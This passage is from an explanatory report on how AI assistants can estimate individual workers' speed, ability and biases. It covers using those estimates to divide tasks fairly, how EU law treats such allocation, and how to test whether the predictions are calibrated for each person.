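Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated characters moving around a grid with rewards and penalties. Some characters saw only nearby rewards, for instance, and others underestimated the risk of slipping. A neural network had to work out which squares each character wanted to reach. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

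| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy choices (the Boltzmann model) | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, starting from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from nearly perfect choices | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last method predicted actions well, even though it was almost useless for finding goals. When the character had no biases, the method predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the same method with a nearly perfect starting point. An assistant could therefore predict Ben's behavior well while being completely wrong about what he wants, and a developer who checked only its predictions would not notice the error.

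Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planner that assumed rational choices did better for all the characters that made no random errors, but it failed badly for some that made them. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants will need a mixture of data and built-in knowledge about human biases. They tested only simulated characters.

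Some mistakes make people easier to understand. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational person who avoids a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their choice doesn't show which one they want. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which does show their preference. Similarly, if Ben overestimates his strength, he will try boxes that a more cautious person would leave, and the assistant will soon learn his limit.

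### Mistaken beliefs

A person may also fail because they misunderstand how something works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They gave a program the spot where players were trying to land, and it searched for a version of the game's physics in which the players' actions would have made sense. They found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did.

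The program then used this to work out where a player expected an action to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would really take it there. All 12 participants played both with and without this help. With it, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions was 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

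Knowing a player's goal was not enough to infer their beliefs if they had only one goal. A player who always heads for the same spot might believe that every button leads there, and a single task can't disprove this. In simulations, the program estimated a person's beliefs more accurately as it saw them pursue more goals, which again suggests observing varied tasks rather than repetitions of one.

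It is less clear that the players had a false belief, because someone who knows the game's true speed but can't react quickly enough might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the physics but can't plan with it fast enough. The help might work in either case, but teaching the game's physics would benefit only players who had misunderstood it.

The study also provides little information about differences between people. The program helped each participant using a model learned from earlier participants, which matched the model learned from the participant's own play.

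### Limited thinking time

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) discuss people who would choose a better option if they could find it. Their example is someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out without getting longer, they go to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change because it predicts choices from how good each option is, not how hard it is to find. An assistant relying on this model might conclude that the person now prefers blue, when a hint about the route would have been more useful.

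Jacob and colleagues' method gives each person or group an *inference budget*, the number of steps they search before choosing. They tried it in three settings:

- **Mazes.** The method recovered the budgets of five simulated characters almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The characters searched in exactly the way the method assumed.
- **Describing colors.** One person described a color so that another could pick it out from three. The method inferred that the least successful pairs used words literally, while better pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. It was hardly any better than a Boltzmann model at identifying the intended color (84.0% against 83.9%).
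- **Chess.** The inferred budget was larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. The method predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for other models that search ahead and 42.1% for one that only imitates people's moves.

In the two human settings, Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to groups of players or games, not to individuals. The budget also doesn't directly measure speed. A strong player may search more positions in the same time or just be more willing to make the effort.

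### Practice and fatigue

Even a correct answer about Ben's abilities can go out of date. Ye and colleagues kept their robot's limitations fixed. Jacob and colleagues let the budget vary from one decision to the next, but not rise or fall steadily over time. Reddy and colleagues assumed that players' beliefs stayed the same, but they expected players to improve with practice, so they varied whether people played first with or without help.

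Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Ben can't lift the box, and he then starts strength training. If someone who can't lift it has a 20% chance each month of becoming able to, the probability that Ben still can't after three months is 0.80 × 0.8³, or 41%. An assistant that kept using 80% would withhold work he could probably do, and might also deprive him of the practice that would improve his ability.

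Fatigue changes a person's ability faster than long-term progress does, and it goes away with rest. Giving more weight to recent evidence helps the assistant track both, but it doesn't separate them. On Monday morning, the assistant would rely most on what Ben did at the end of Friday's shift, when he was probably tired. It should record how long he had been working and estimate the effect of tiredness separately from his long-term progress. Tiredness can make people both less able and less willing, so a box left at the end of a shift is weak evidence about either.

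### Asking or testing

The assistant could also ask Ben whether he can lift the box. He may have hurt his back last week, which the assistant couldn't learn from watching whether he moves the box. Suppose 90% of people who can't lift it say so, while 30% of reluctant people claim they can't as an excuse and 2% of willing people say they can't. If Ben has left the box once and then says he can't lift it, the probability that he is telling the truth rises from 0.41 to 0.71. That is a larger rise than if he had left the box on a second ordinary occasion, but a smaller one than if he had left it on an urgent occasion.

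His answer is much weaker evidence if he has a reason to mislead. If reluctant people claimed to be unable as often as people who really were unable, asking would raise the probability only to 0.45.

People can also be wrong about themselves. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This is an example of the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people don't fully see their own biases. The assistant can correct for some of these errors. If Ben's jobs usually take 30% longer than he predicts, it can add 30% to his next estimate.

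Small tests avoid some of these problems because the assistant knows what the person is trying to do. With Ben's agreement, the assistant could add ten parts to his tray that an inspector has already checked, and ask him to sort them as well as he can. The test would take him about 12 minutes and would measure his ability, whereas his ordinary work also reflects his preferences.

The most informative tests can be unpleasant for the person taking them. In an item-response model with no guessing, the information from one item is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task Ben gets right half the time and 0.09 for one he gets right 90% of the time. The AI would need nearly three of the easier tasks to learn as much as it would from one of the harder ones, but Ben would fail half of the harder ones. He may find that discouraging, or worry that his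 manager will see the results. If the test involves lifting a heavy box, he could also get hurt.

It is better, then, to ask Ben about lifting, while a short test of his sorting is probably worth the trouble. The assistant should not fake an emergency to see whether he will lift the box. If he found out, he might ignore the next real one. He should also be free to refuse a test without the assistant recording a failure, since a refusal, like leaving the box on the floor, doesn't show whether he is unable to do the task or chooses not to.

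## Dividing work among people of different speed and ability

Once an assistant has estimated each person's speed and ability, it can use those estimates to decide who does which job. This may help the team finish sooner, but it also determines how each person spends the day.

Suppose ten parts need sorting, ten others need inspecting, and every job takes that worker's median time. If Ana sorts and Ben inspects, she finishes in 400 seconds and he finishes in 500, so the work takes 500 seconds. If they swap, Ben needs 700 seconds to sort, so the work takes 700. A planner that used average times for both of them (55 seconds to sort a part and 47.5 to inspect one) would predict 550 seconds either way and have no basis for choosing.

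A planner also needs to compare how much time the faster person saves on each task. Ana is faster at both tasks, so a planner that gave each job to the fastest person would give her all 20, which would take her 850 seconds while Ben did nothing. She beats Ben by 30 seconds a part at sorting but only 5 at inspecting, so sorting is the better use of her time. The quickest plan is for Ana to sort all ten parts and inspect one, which takes her 445 seconds, while Ben inspects the other nine in 450. This plan is also more accurate than one in which Ben sorts, because Ana sorts 90% of parts correctly and Ben only 50%.

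Most of this gain comes from Ben being much slower at one task than at the other. If he took 1.25 times as long as Ana on every task, the assistant would only need to give him fewer jobs, and which jobs he got would hardly matter.

### Scheduling people who are still learning

Real schedulers have to cope with times that vary from job to job and fall with practice. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies*, built one that allows for both. It gives each person a learning curve for each task:

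T = c + k e^(−βi)

T is the time the scheduler expects the person to take on attempt i, and c is the time they will settle at after plenty of practice. k sets how much slower they are at the start, and β sets how quickly they improve. Eighteen people assembled six LEGO kits five times each to test whether the curve fits. For one kit, the fitted curve falls from about 212 seconds on the first attempt to 107 on the fifth.

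A new worker starts with the average person's curve. After each job, a Kalman filter, which corrects an estimate using its latest error, adjusts that worker's c, k and β. This is harder than estimating a constant speed, because a quick job could reflect improvement or just luck. In simulations, using individual curves instead of the population's average for everyone reduced the total prediction error over 20 repetitions by an average of 59%.

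The scheduler also has to decide how often to try people on tasks they haven't done much, which researchers call *exploration*. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of

z = z₁ + λz₂

Here z₁ is the *makespan*, the time until the last job is finished. z₂ measures how unevenly the team has practiced. It is the mean, over all people and tasks, of how far a person's number of attempts at a task is from the team's average for that task. The weight λ (lambda) is in seconds, and a higher value lets the scheduler choose a slower plan for the sake of variety.

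An example shows how λ limits exploration. Each batch of ten parts counts as one task, and in the first round Ana sorted and Ben inspected. Repeating this would give z₂ = 1, and swapping would give z₂ = 0. The scheduler estimates that repeating will take 500 seconds. It has only average times for Ben sorting and Ana inspecting, so it estimates 550 seconds for the swap. With λ = 60, the repeat scores 560 and the swap scores 550, so the scheduler chooses the swap. The round takes 700 seconds. Once its estimates reflect the actual times, the scheduler won't swap them again, because swapping takes 200 seconds longer and the penalty for repeating is only 60. With λ = 40, the repeat would have scored 540, so the scheduler would never have tried the swap. The swap didn't help here, but it would have if Ben had been an unusually quick sorter.

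Deadlines set another limit. Suppose job times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. Ben's ten inspections then take 500 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 47 seconds. He has a 95% chance of finishing within 578 seconds. The swap would need 628 seconds for the same 95% chance, so a deadline of 600 seconds would rule it out. But this protection depends on the estimates. A scheduler that allowed for variation between jobs but not between people would have permitted the swap under a deadline of 650 seconds, and the team would have missed the deadline by 50 seconds.

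If the scheduler divided the 5% risk equally among the ten inspections, each would need a 99.5% chance of finishing in its allotted time. The scheduler would then have to allow about 89 seconds per part, or 886 in total. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this wasted time by dividing the risk among deadlines, which are usually far fewer than jobs.

The scheduler was tested on simulated teams of three over ten rounds. The table shows how much shorter the average round was than it would have been if the team had kept its first schedule.

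| Scheduler | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for better schedules, without updating its estimates | 0.1% | −0.3% |
| Also learns individual curves | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Also explores | 4.5% | 1.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the individual estimates. The paper's reported improvement of 44.8% for 20 tasks is the sum of the gains in ten rounds, so the average of 4.5% per round is more useful. Even that may overstate the benefit, because for each task every simulated worker came from either the fastest or the slowest quarter of the population. Practice alone made teams that never changed their schedule about 35% faster, a much larger effect than choosing the right person for each job.

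### Testing the scheduler with people

The researchers then ran an experiment with 90 people working in pairs. In each of five rounds, a robot fetched six LEGO kits and assigned three to each person. One version of the scheduler never explored (λ = 0), one explored moderately (an average λ of 25), and one explored heavily at first (λ = 50).

Compared with their first round, pairs improved most with heavy exploration and least with moderate exploration. The researchers suspect that the moderate version stopped exploring before trying enough assignments. Heavy exploration was significantly better than none only when the researchers compared 27 sessions that had similar first-round times. The paper gives p = 0.0036 for the overall difference between the three versions, but its test statistic corresponds to p = 0.036, so either the p-value or the statistic is probably a misprint.

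People felt they worked better with the robot when it explored heavily than when it didn't explore. The slower member of each pair also trusted the robot more when it explored, perhaps because the workload evened out after the first few rounds. But the robot also said it was going to mix things up when it explored, whereas otherwise it said the new schedule was "based on the time you took in the previous round". Slower workers might well prefer the first remark regardless of the schedule, which could also explain why they trusted the robot more.

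Everyone in this experiment got the same number of kits, so the results show the effect of a machine changing people's tasks but not their share of the work. *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams* (2023) continues this research with a neural network that schedules human-robot teams over repeated rounds.

### When the AI can do the job itself

An AI that works with one person also has to decide whether to do a job or leave it to them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a maze that a language model and a person try to solve together. Each controls one character, and the team wins when either character reaches the target. Only one character can move per turn. The model can move its own character or give the person the turn, with or without recommending a direction. The model sees the whole maze, while the person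 sees only the area around their character.

The researchers first measured how well each of four models solved 50 mazes alone. They then varied the starting positions in the shared maze. In one condition the model needed five moves to reach the target and the person needed seven, in another the reverse was true, and in the third both needed five. Four people played ten mazes in each condition with each model, making 480 games. The table shows how often the model gave the person the first turn.

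| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person mainly when the person was closer, which saved time. When the person was closer, games with GPT 5.6 Sol took 5.45 turns on average, while its own character would have needed at least seven. Command R involved the person often, but not particularly when it would help. How often an AI hands over work is therefore a poor measure of how well it divides the work.

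The four players wrote the study themselves, and the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the true rate with the person closer could be from 60% to 100%. More importantly, the person's advantage was their position, not their skill, so the model could work out from the map who was closer without learning anything about the person. To work out who has the advantage at the workbench, it would first have to find out how well Ben sorts.

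The models also kept control of the direction by recommending a move whenever they gave the person the first turn. When the distances were equal, the three stronger models moved their own character at least 97.5% of the time. That does no harm in a maze, but at work it would leave a person who was exactly as good as the AI with almost nothing to do.

### Guaranteeing everyone a share

One way to prevent this is to guarantee each person a minimum share of the work. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested such a rule in a version of Tetris that two strangers played online for a joint score. On each of 30 turns, an algorithm chose which player would place the next seven blocks.

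The algorithm treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each player a rating:

average score + 2√(ln T / n)

T is the total number of turns, and n is the number that player has had. The second term is a bonus for players the algorithm has less data on. The player with the higher rating gets the turn, unless the minimum-share rule reserves it. With a minimum share of 25%, the rule reserves one turn in every four for each player and leaves two for the algorithm to assign. With 33%, it leaves one turn in three, and with 50%, the players alternate.

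The experiment had no condition without a minimum, because pilot games without one had divided the turns much as the 25% rule did. The size of the bonus helps explain this. After 30 turns, a player who has had 10 gets a bonus of 1.17, and one who has had 20 gets 0.82. Scores run roughly from 0 to 1, so a player has to score about 0.34 higher on average to earn twice as many turns. Over thousands of turns the bonuses would shrink, and without a minimum the weaker player would hardly ever play.

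Among the 282 participants, the weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = 0.037). They also trusted it more with equal turns than with the 25% minimum, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.061). With the 25% minimum, they rated the number of blocks they received as less fair than the stronger players did (3.97 versus 4.82 on a seven-point scale). One participant thought it made sense to give the better player more turns, but said this was why it felt unfair.

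Claure and colleagues expected fairness to lower the team's score, since the better player would get fewer turns. They found no significant difference, and the median score was higher when the turns were more equal. The weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had a smaller share, perhaps because they tried less hard. If so, an algorithm that gives someone fewer turns because it rates them as weak can make that rating come true. However, the researchers classed players as strong or weak by how they did in the same game, so bad luck could both make someone look weak and reduce their turns. The result is a good reason to test a minimum share at work, but a short online game can't show that it wouldn't reduce performance there.

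### Who bears the cost

At the workbench, giving Ben a minimum share of two of the ten parts raises the shortest possible finishing time from 450 seconds to 490. On average, 0.8 more parts also end up in the wrong bin.

In return, the employer gets a second person who can sort. If Ana always does the sorting, Ben has no chance to improve, and when she is away he will still take 700 seconds to sort ten parts and get about half of them wrong. People in the LEGO study halved their time on one kit over five attempts, so some gaps between workers may mostly reflect practice. Exploration gives people some variety, but it stops being useful to the scheduler once its estimates are good, and Ben may not have had enough practice by then. Little research covers these long-term effects. Wang and colleagues found that studies of people working with AI agents concentrate on roles and coordination and neglect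 how teams improve over time.

Dividing work by individual ability can also turn into dividing it by group. Suppose the assistant expects workers over 55 to be slow sorters and sends them all to inspection on their first day. Records of each worker's sorting would correct a wrong guess, but only if they get to sort. The assistant can avoid this problem by starting with the same estimate for everyone and letting each new worker try every task. A few minutes of sorting can prevent a mistake that could last for years.

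Dividing work by an accurate estimate can be unfair too. If the bench is too high for a worker who uses a wheelchair, their sorting times will be slow, and the assistant will give the sorting to someone else. Lowering the bench would be better, but an assistant that can only reassign tasks will never suggest it.

An assistant that times every job also records every pause and every bad day, but it doesn't need to keep most of this data. To update its estimate of Ben's usual speed, it needs only the number of parts he has sorted and a running average of their log times, so it can delete the individual times. It could also test people briefly instead of watching them all day. *Predicting Individual Human Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Kolb, Ravichandar and Chernova, 2021) proposes short cognitive tests for this purpose, in response to earlier work that largely ignored differences between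 people. Neither measure stops a manager from using Ben's average in a pay review. Preventing that requires a rule about who may see the average and what they may use it for.

The fastest person may also object. In the quickest plan, Ana does 11 jobs and Ben does nine, so at that rate she would do 22% more than him over a full day. They work for almost the same time, which is arguably fairer than making Ana work 850 seconds while Ben watches. But if they earn the same, she has a reason to slow down, which would make the assistant's estimate of her speed wrong. Paying her for the extra work or letting her finish early would reduce that incentive.

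The quickest plan also leaves Ana almost no time to rest, whereas letting her sort while Ben inspects everything gives her a 100-second break. Liu and colleagues note that fatigue had little effect in their 45-minute sessions but could matter in an eight-hour job. A scheduler for a full shift should plan around a pace that Ana can sustain.

### How EU law treats task allocation

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it to allocate tasks to workers "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or to monitor or evaluate their performance. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

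The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain why task allocation is on the list of high-risk uses. Complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, and a worker who gets only repetitive ones may never advance. Allocating tasks by personal traits can also repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, older workers or people with disabilities.

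According to the draft, personal traits include "inferred productivity traits", and behavior includes response times and reliability. In one of its examples, a law firm's system scores junior lawyers on billing hours, turnaround times and how quickly they answer emails, then uses the scores to assign cases. This system is high-risk, and so is a scheduler that gives the most important shifts to the workers it ranks highest. An assistant that gives the sorting to Ana because it has measured her as faster would very probably be high-risk too.

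Criteria unrelated to a worker's behavior or traits fall outside this part of the category. An assistant could assign jobs by who is available, who is nearest or who has a forklift permit, provided these criteria aren't a proxy for something like ethnicity. Bringing the next component to whoever is free looks closer to this kind of allocation, but also recording each person's speed might count as monitoring performance.

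Under the draft, a system that warns only the worker about possible mistakes, and doesn't report to the employer or press for more output, should not be high-risk. A system that measures fatigue purely for safety also falls outside the high-risk category, but one that uses the same measurements to judge performance may be high-risk.

Employers can't avoid the rules just by having a manager approve the schedule. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

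These obligations were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi criticizes the delay in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) because workers and others will wait longer for important safeguards. The guidelines could still change. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In the meantime, employers who time their workers still have to comply with EU data protection and equality law.

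## Testing whether a partner model is calibrated

Giving Ana most of the sorting makes sense only if the assistant's estimates of her and Ben are accurate. A developer can check them by recording each prediction before the work starts and comparing it with what happens. Predictions of success and of time need different measures, and both can seem accurate when averaged across people even if they are wrong for each person.

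### Predictions of success

A partner model is calibrated for success if the probabilities it gives match how often people succeed. To check this, a developer groups the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and plots each bin's observed success rate against its average prediction. The resulting *reliability curve* follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated. GPT-4.1's overestimates of chemistry students would put its curve far below the diagonal.

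The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |s_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, s_b is the observed success rate in the bin, and p_b is the average prediction in the bin. The ECE is the average gap between p_b and s_b, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction and its outcome:

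Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The outcome yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. If a person's true success rate is q, a prediction of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term comes from error in the prediction, and the second comes from chance, which no prediction can remove.

Suppose the assistant gives both Ana and Ben a 70% chance of sorting each part correctly, and they sort equal numbers of parts.

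| | True success rate | Error of the 70% prediction | Expected Brier score, predicting 70% | Expected Brier score, predicting the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20 points too low | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 50% | 20 points too high | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 70% | none | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Apart from chance variation, the ECE of the pooled predictions is zero, even though the assistant's prediction is off by 20 percentage points for each person. The Brier score of 0.21 doesn't reveal the error either, because the assistant would get the same score if everyone really did succeed 70% of the time. The developer can detect the error only by examining each person separately or by comparing the score with that of a model that distinguishes between people.

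A real system shows the same effect with types of question instead of people. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.073 over all 1,065 questions, but 0.143 when the researchers calculated it for each type and averaged the results. The model was 5 points underconfident on the largest type and 22 points overconfident on another, so the errors partly canceled out in the overall figure. Some of the increase may be noise, though, because the average gives a type with 25 questions as much weight as one with hundreds.

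### Predictions of time

The simplest measure for time predictions is *interval coverage*. If the assistant predicts a range for 80% of a person's times, about 80% of them should fall inside it. With a median of 70 seconds and the spread of 0.4 used earlier, Ben's 80% range is 42 to 117 seconds.

Coverage can also mislead. Suppose the assistant uses one distribution for both workers that pools equal numbers of Ana's and Ben's times. Its 80% range is then 28 to 100 seconds, which contains 80% of each worker's times. But 19% of Ben's times are above the range and 1% are below it, and the reverse is true for Ana. Testing each person separately would reveal the error only if the developer also counted the misses on each side.

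The *probability integral transform* uses the whole distribution. For each completed part, the developer calculates

u = F(t)

where t is the time the person took and F(t) is the probability the assistant had given to a time of t or less. If the predictions are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the same principle for checking Bayesian estimates. With the shared distribution, the values of u for Ana and Ben together are evenly spread and average 0.5. Ben's alone average 0.67 and Ana's 0.33, so the assistant expects him to be faster than he is and her to be slower.

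A model can pass this test with ranges that are too wide to be useful, as the shared distribution does for the two workers together. The *continuous ranked probability score* also rewards narrow predictions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ t])² dx

The term 1[x ≥ t] is 0 when x is less than the observed time t and 1 otherwise. The score is therefore low when the predicted distribution is concentrated near the observed time. The score is in seconds and equals the absolute error if the assistant predicts a single time. In this example, the shared distribution scores 16.1 seconds on average, and separate distributions for Ana and Ben score 13.3.

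### Calibration, accuracy and usefulness

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. A developer who measured only accuracy couldn't distinguish a model that gives Ana and Ben each a 70% chance of success from one that gives their true rates, 90% for Ana and 50% for Ben. Both models lead the assistant to predict that Ana will succeed, which is right 90% of the time. For Ben, either answer is right half the time, so both models are 70% accurate overall.

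*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. The researchers asked language models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 72 of the reader's earlier reactions. They tested models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, before and after training them on other readers' reactions.

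| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Smaller model, before training | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| Larger model, before training | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| Smaller model, after training | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| Larger model, after training | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

Before training, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but had a higher calibration error. It was almost as confident when wrong (72%) as when right (75%). Using the reader's past share of likes, which needs no language model, would have worked better. Training on the task improved both accuracy and calibration.

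A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so a program that always predicted a 61% chance of a like would have an ECE close to zero. It would be no help in deciding which comments to show to whom. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, well above the larger trained model's 0.16.

The study also calculates its calibration errors by pooling predictions for 783 readers, about 18 for each. A model with an ECE of 0.006 could still be substantially wrong about individual readers, as the 70% prediction was about Ana and Ben. The models predicted preferences, so the results don't show that training would work as well for ability or speed.

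Poorly calibrated predictions can still be useful if they put people in the right order. If the assistant gave Ana a 60% chance and Ben 20%, both predictions would be 30 points too low, but the assistant would still give the sorting to Ana. The error would matter if the factory had an inspector recheck the work of anyone whose predicted chance was below 65%, because the inspector would waste time on Ana's parts.

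*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across many datasets, including social surveys and medical records. The median ECE was about 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model, and many predictions were consistently too high or too low. Yet in the median dataset, when one person had the characteristic being predicted and another didn't, GPT-4o-mini gave the first a higher probability 72% of the time. Its more extreme predictions also tended to be more accurate, so it could pass doubtful cases to a human. These are older models, but an assistant built on a newer one needs the same two checks.

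### How many trials a test needs

Testing each person separately takes a lot of data. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. If Ben gets 10 of 20 parts right, that isn't clear evidence against a prediction of 70%, because a result at least that far off in either direction would occur about one time in twelve even if the prediction were correct. To measure his success rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 320 trials, or more than six hours of Ben's sorting.

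Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain that measures like the ECE ignore the direction of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of canceling. For a perfectly calibrated prediction, the expected gap is

σ √(2/π)

where σ is the standard error. That is about 8 points with 20 trials and 0.8 with 2,000. If a factory had 20 trials from workers with a disability and 2,000 from everyone else, a perfectly calibrated model would seem ten times worse for the disabled workers. The bias mostly disappears when the true error is large. With 20 trials, the 20-point error about Ben would appear as 20.3 points on average.

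Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose correcting for this by finding the true error that would produce the observed gap on average. If the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would produce, the corrected value is zero. In their simulations, the version that scaled the whole curve by one factor removed the most bias, though it could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias.

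A developer can also simulate the effect of chance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which used language models to estimate risks, generated 10,000 sets of results from a simulated, perfectly calibrated panel and calculated the ECE of each. On a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, chance produced an ECE of up to 0.6 points. The real models scored between 2.1 and 4.5, so their errors were small but too large to be explained by chance.

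When there are too few trials per person, a developer can test groups. If 20 older workers sort 20 parts each, treating the 400 trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the group. This is too low, because trials from the same person are not independent. If the model's true errors vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 3.2 points.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between testing people separately and combining their data. It moves each person's estimated error toward the group average, and does so more when there is less data on that person. Suppose the average error is zero and true errors again have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the assistant's predictions for one worker are off by 20 points over 20 trials, the pooled estimate is about 10 points. With the same gap over 200 trials, it is about 18. The drawback is that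 the method can understate a large error. Ben's true error is 20 points, so an estimate of 10 after 20 trials would be half the correct size.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with hospitals. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, using data on 2,489 patients in 14 groups, mostly single hospitals, of 38 to 360 patients each. Their methods produce an average calibration curve, a curve for each hospital, and a range for the curve of a hospital not yet studied. For the individual curves, they recommend a partial-pooling method, especially when hospitals have few patients. With workers in place of hospitals, a factory could use the range to judge how wrong the model might be about its next employee. Estimating the range requires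 data from a good number of workers, so Ana and Ben alone would not be enough.

### Testing on new people

The people in the test should be different from those in the training data. If a developer puts a random 80% of all trials into training and the other 20% into testing, the model will have trained on most of each person's work before it predicts the rest. The test is then a poor measure of how well the model will predict the work of someone new. Schwager and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a reader's reactions in either the training set or the test set. An assistant that keeps long-term records needs a second test, in which it learns from a person's earlier work and predicts their later work.

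The developer should report results for slow and less able people separately, because an average that includes quick and able people can hide errors in the predictions about them. Ideally, the developer assigns people to these groups using one set of trials and tests the predictions on another. The worker with the lowest score over 20 trials has probably been unlucky as well as less able, and will tend to do better next time. If the developer used the same trials for both purposes, a correct prediction for that worker would look too high.

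Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show why results should be reported separately for each group. They had people and language models play customers talking to the same shopping assistant, then compared the assistant's success rates at six levels of task difficulty. The average gap between real and simulated customers was 15.1 points for all US participants, 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The two dialect groups had roughly 120 and 100 people, each doing four tasks. By the formula above, chance would add about 5 points to both groups' figures, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Results for smaller groups are less certain. The gap was 20.5 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or older, but there were only 22 of them, and even a perfect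 simulation would show a gap of about 10 points for a group that small.

### Testing the program with imaginary workers

An assistant that uses Bayes' rule can make bad predictions because of a programming error. *Simulation-based calibration* tests for this with imaginary workers whose true speeds the developer knows. Using the method of Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, the developer would do the following:

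1. Draw a worker's true median time at random from the prior.
2. Simulate that worker's times for ten parts.
3. Give the times to the program and draw 99 values from its resulting estimate of the median.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true median.

Across many imaginary workers, every count from 0 to 99 should be about equally common. If both very low and very high counts are too common, the program is overconfident. If middle counts are too common, its estimates are too vague. If the counts are mostly low or mostly high, its estimates are biased.

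Suppose the spread between workers is 0.3, but a programmer enters 0.1. After ten parts, the program's 90% ranges would contain the true median for only about half the workers, and the counts would be highest at both ends.

The method tests the program but not its assumptions. If the programmer used a spread of 0.1 both to generate the simulated workers and to estimate their speeds, the program would pass even though real workers vary three times as much.

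Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the usual version of this check also can't detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior. Such a program would always treat Ana and Ben identically. They solve this by comparing how well the true value and the 99 drawn values explain the simulated times. If the program has ignored the times, the true value will usually explain them better than the draws do.

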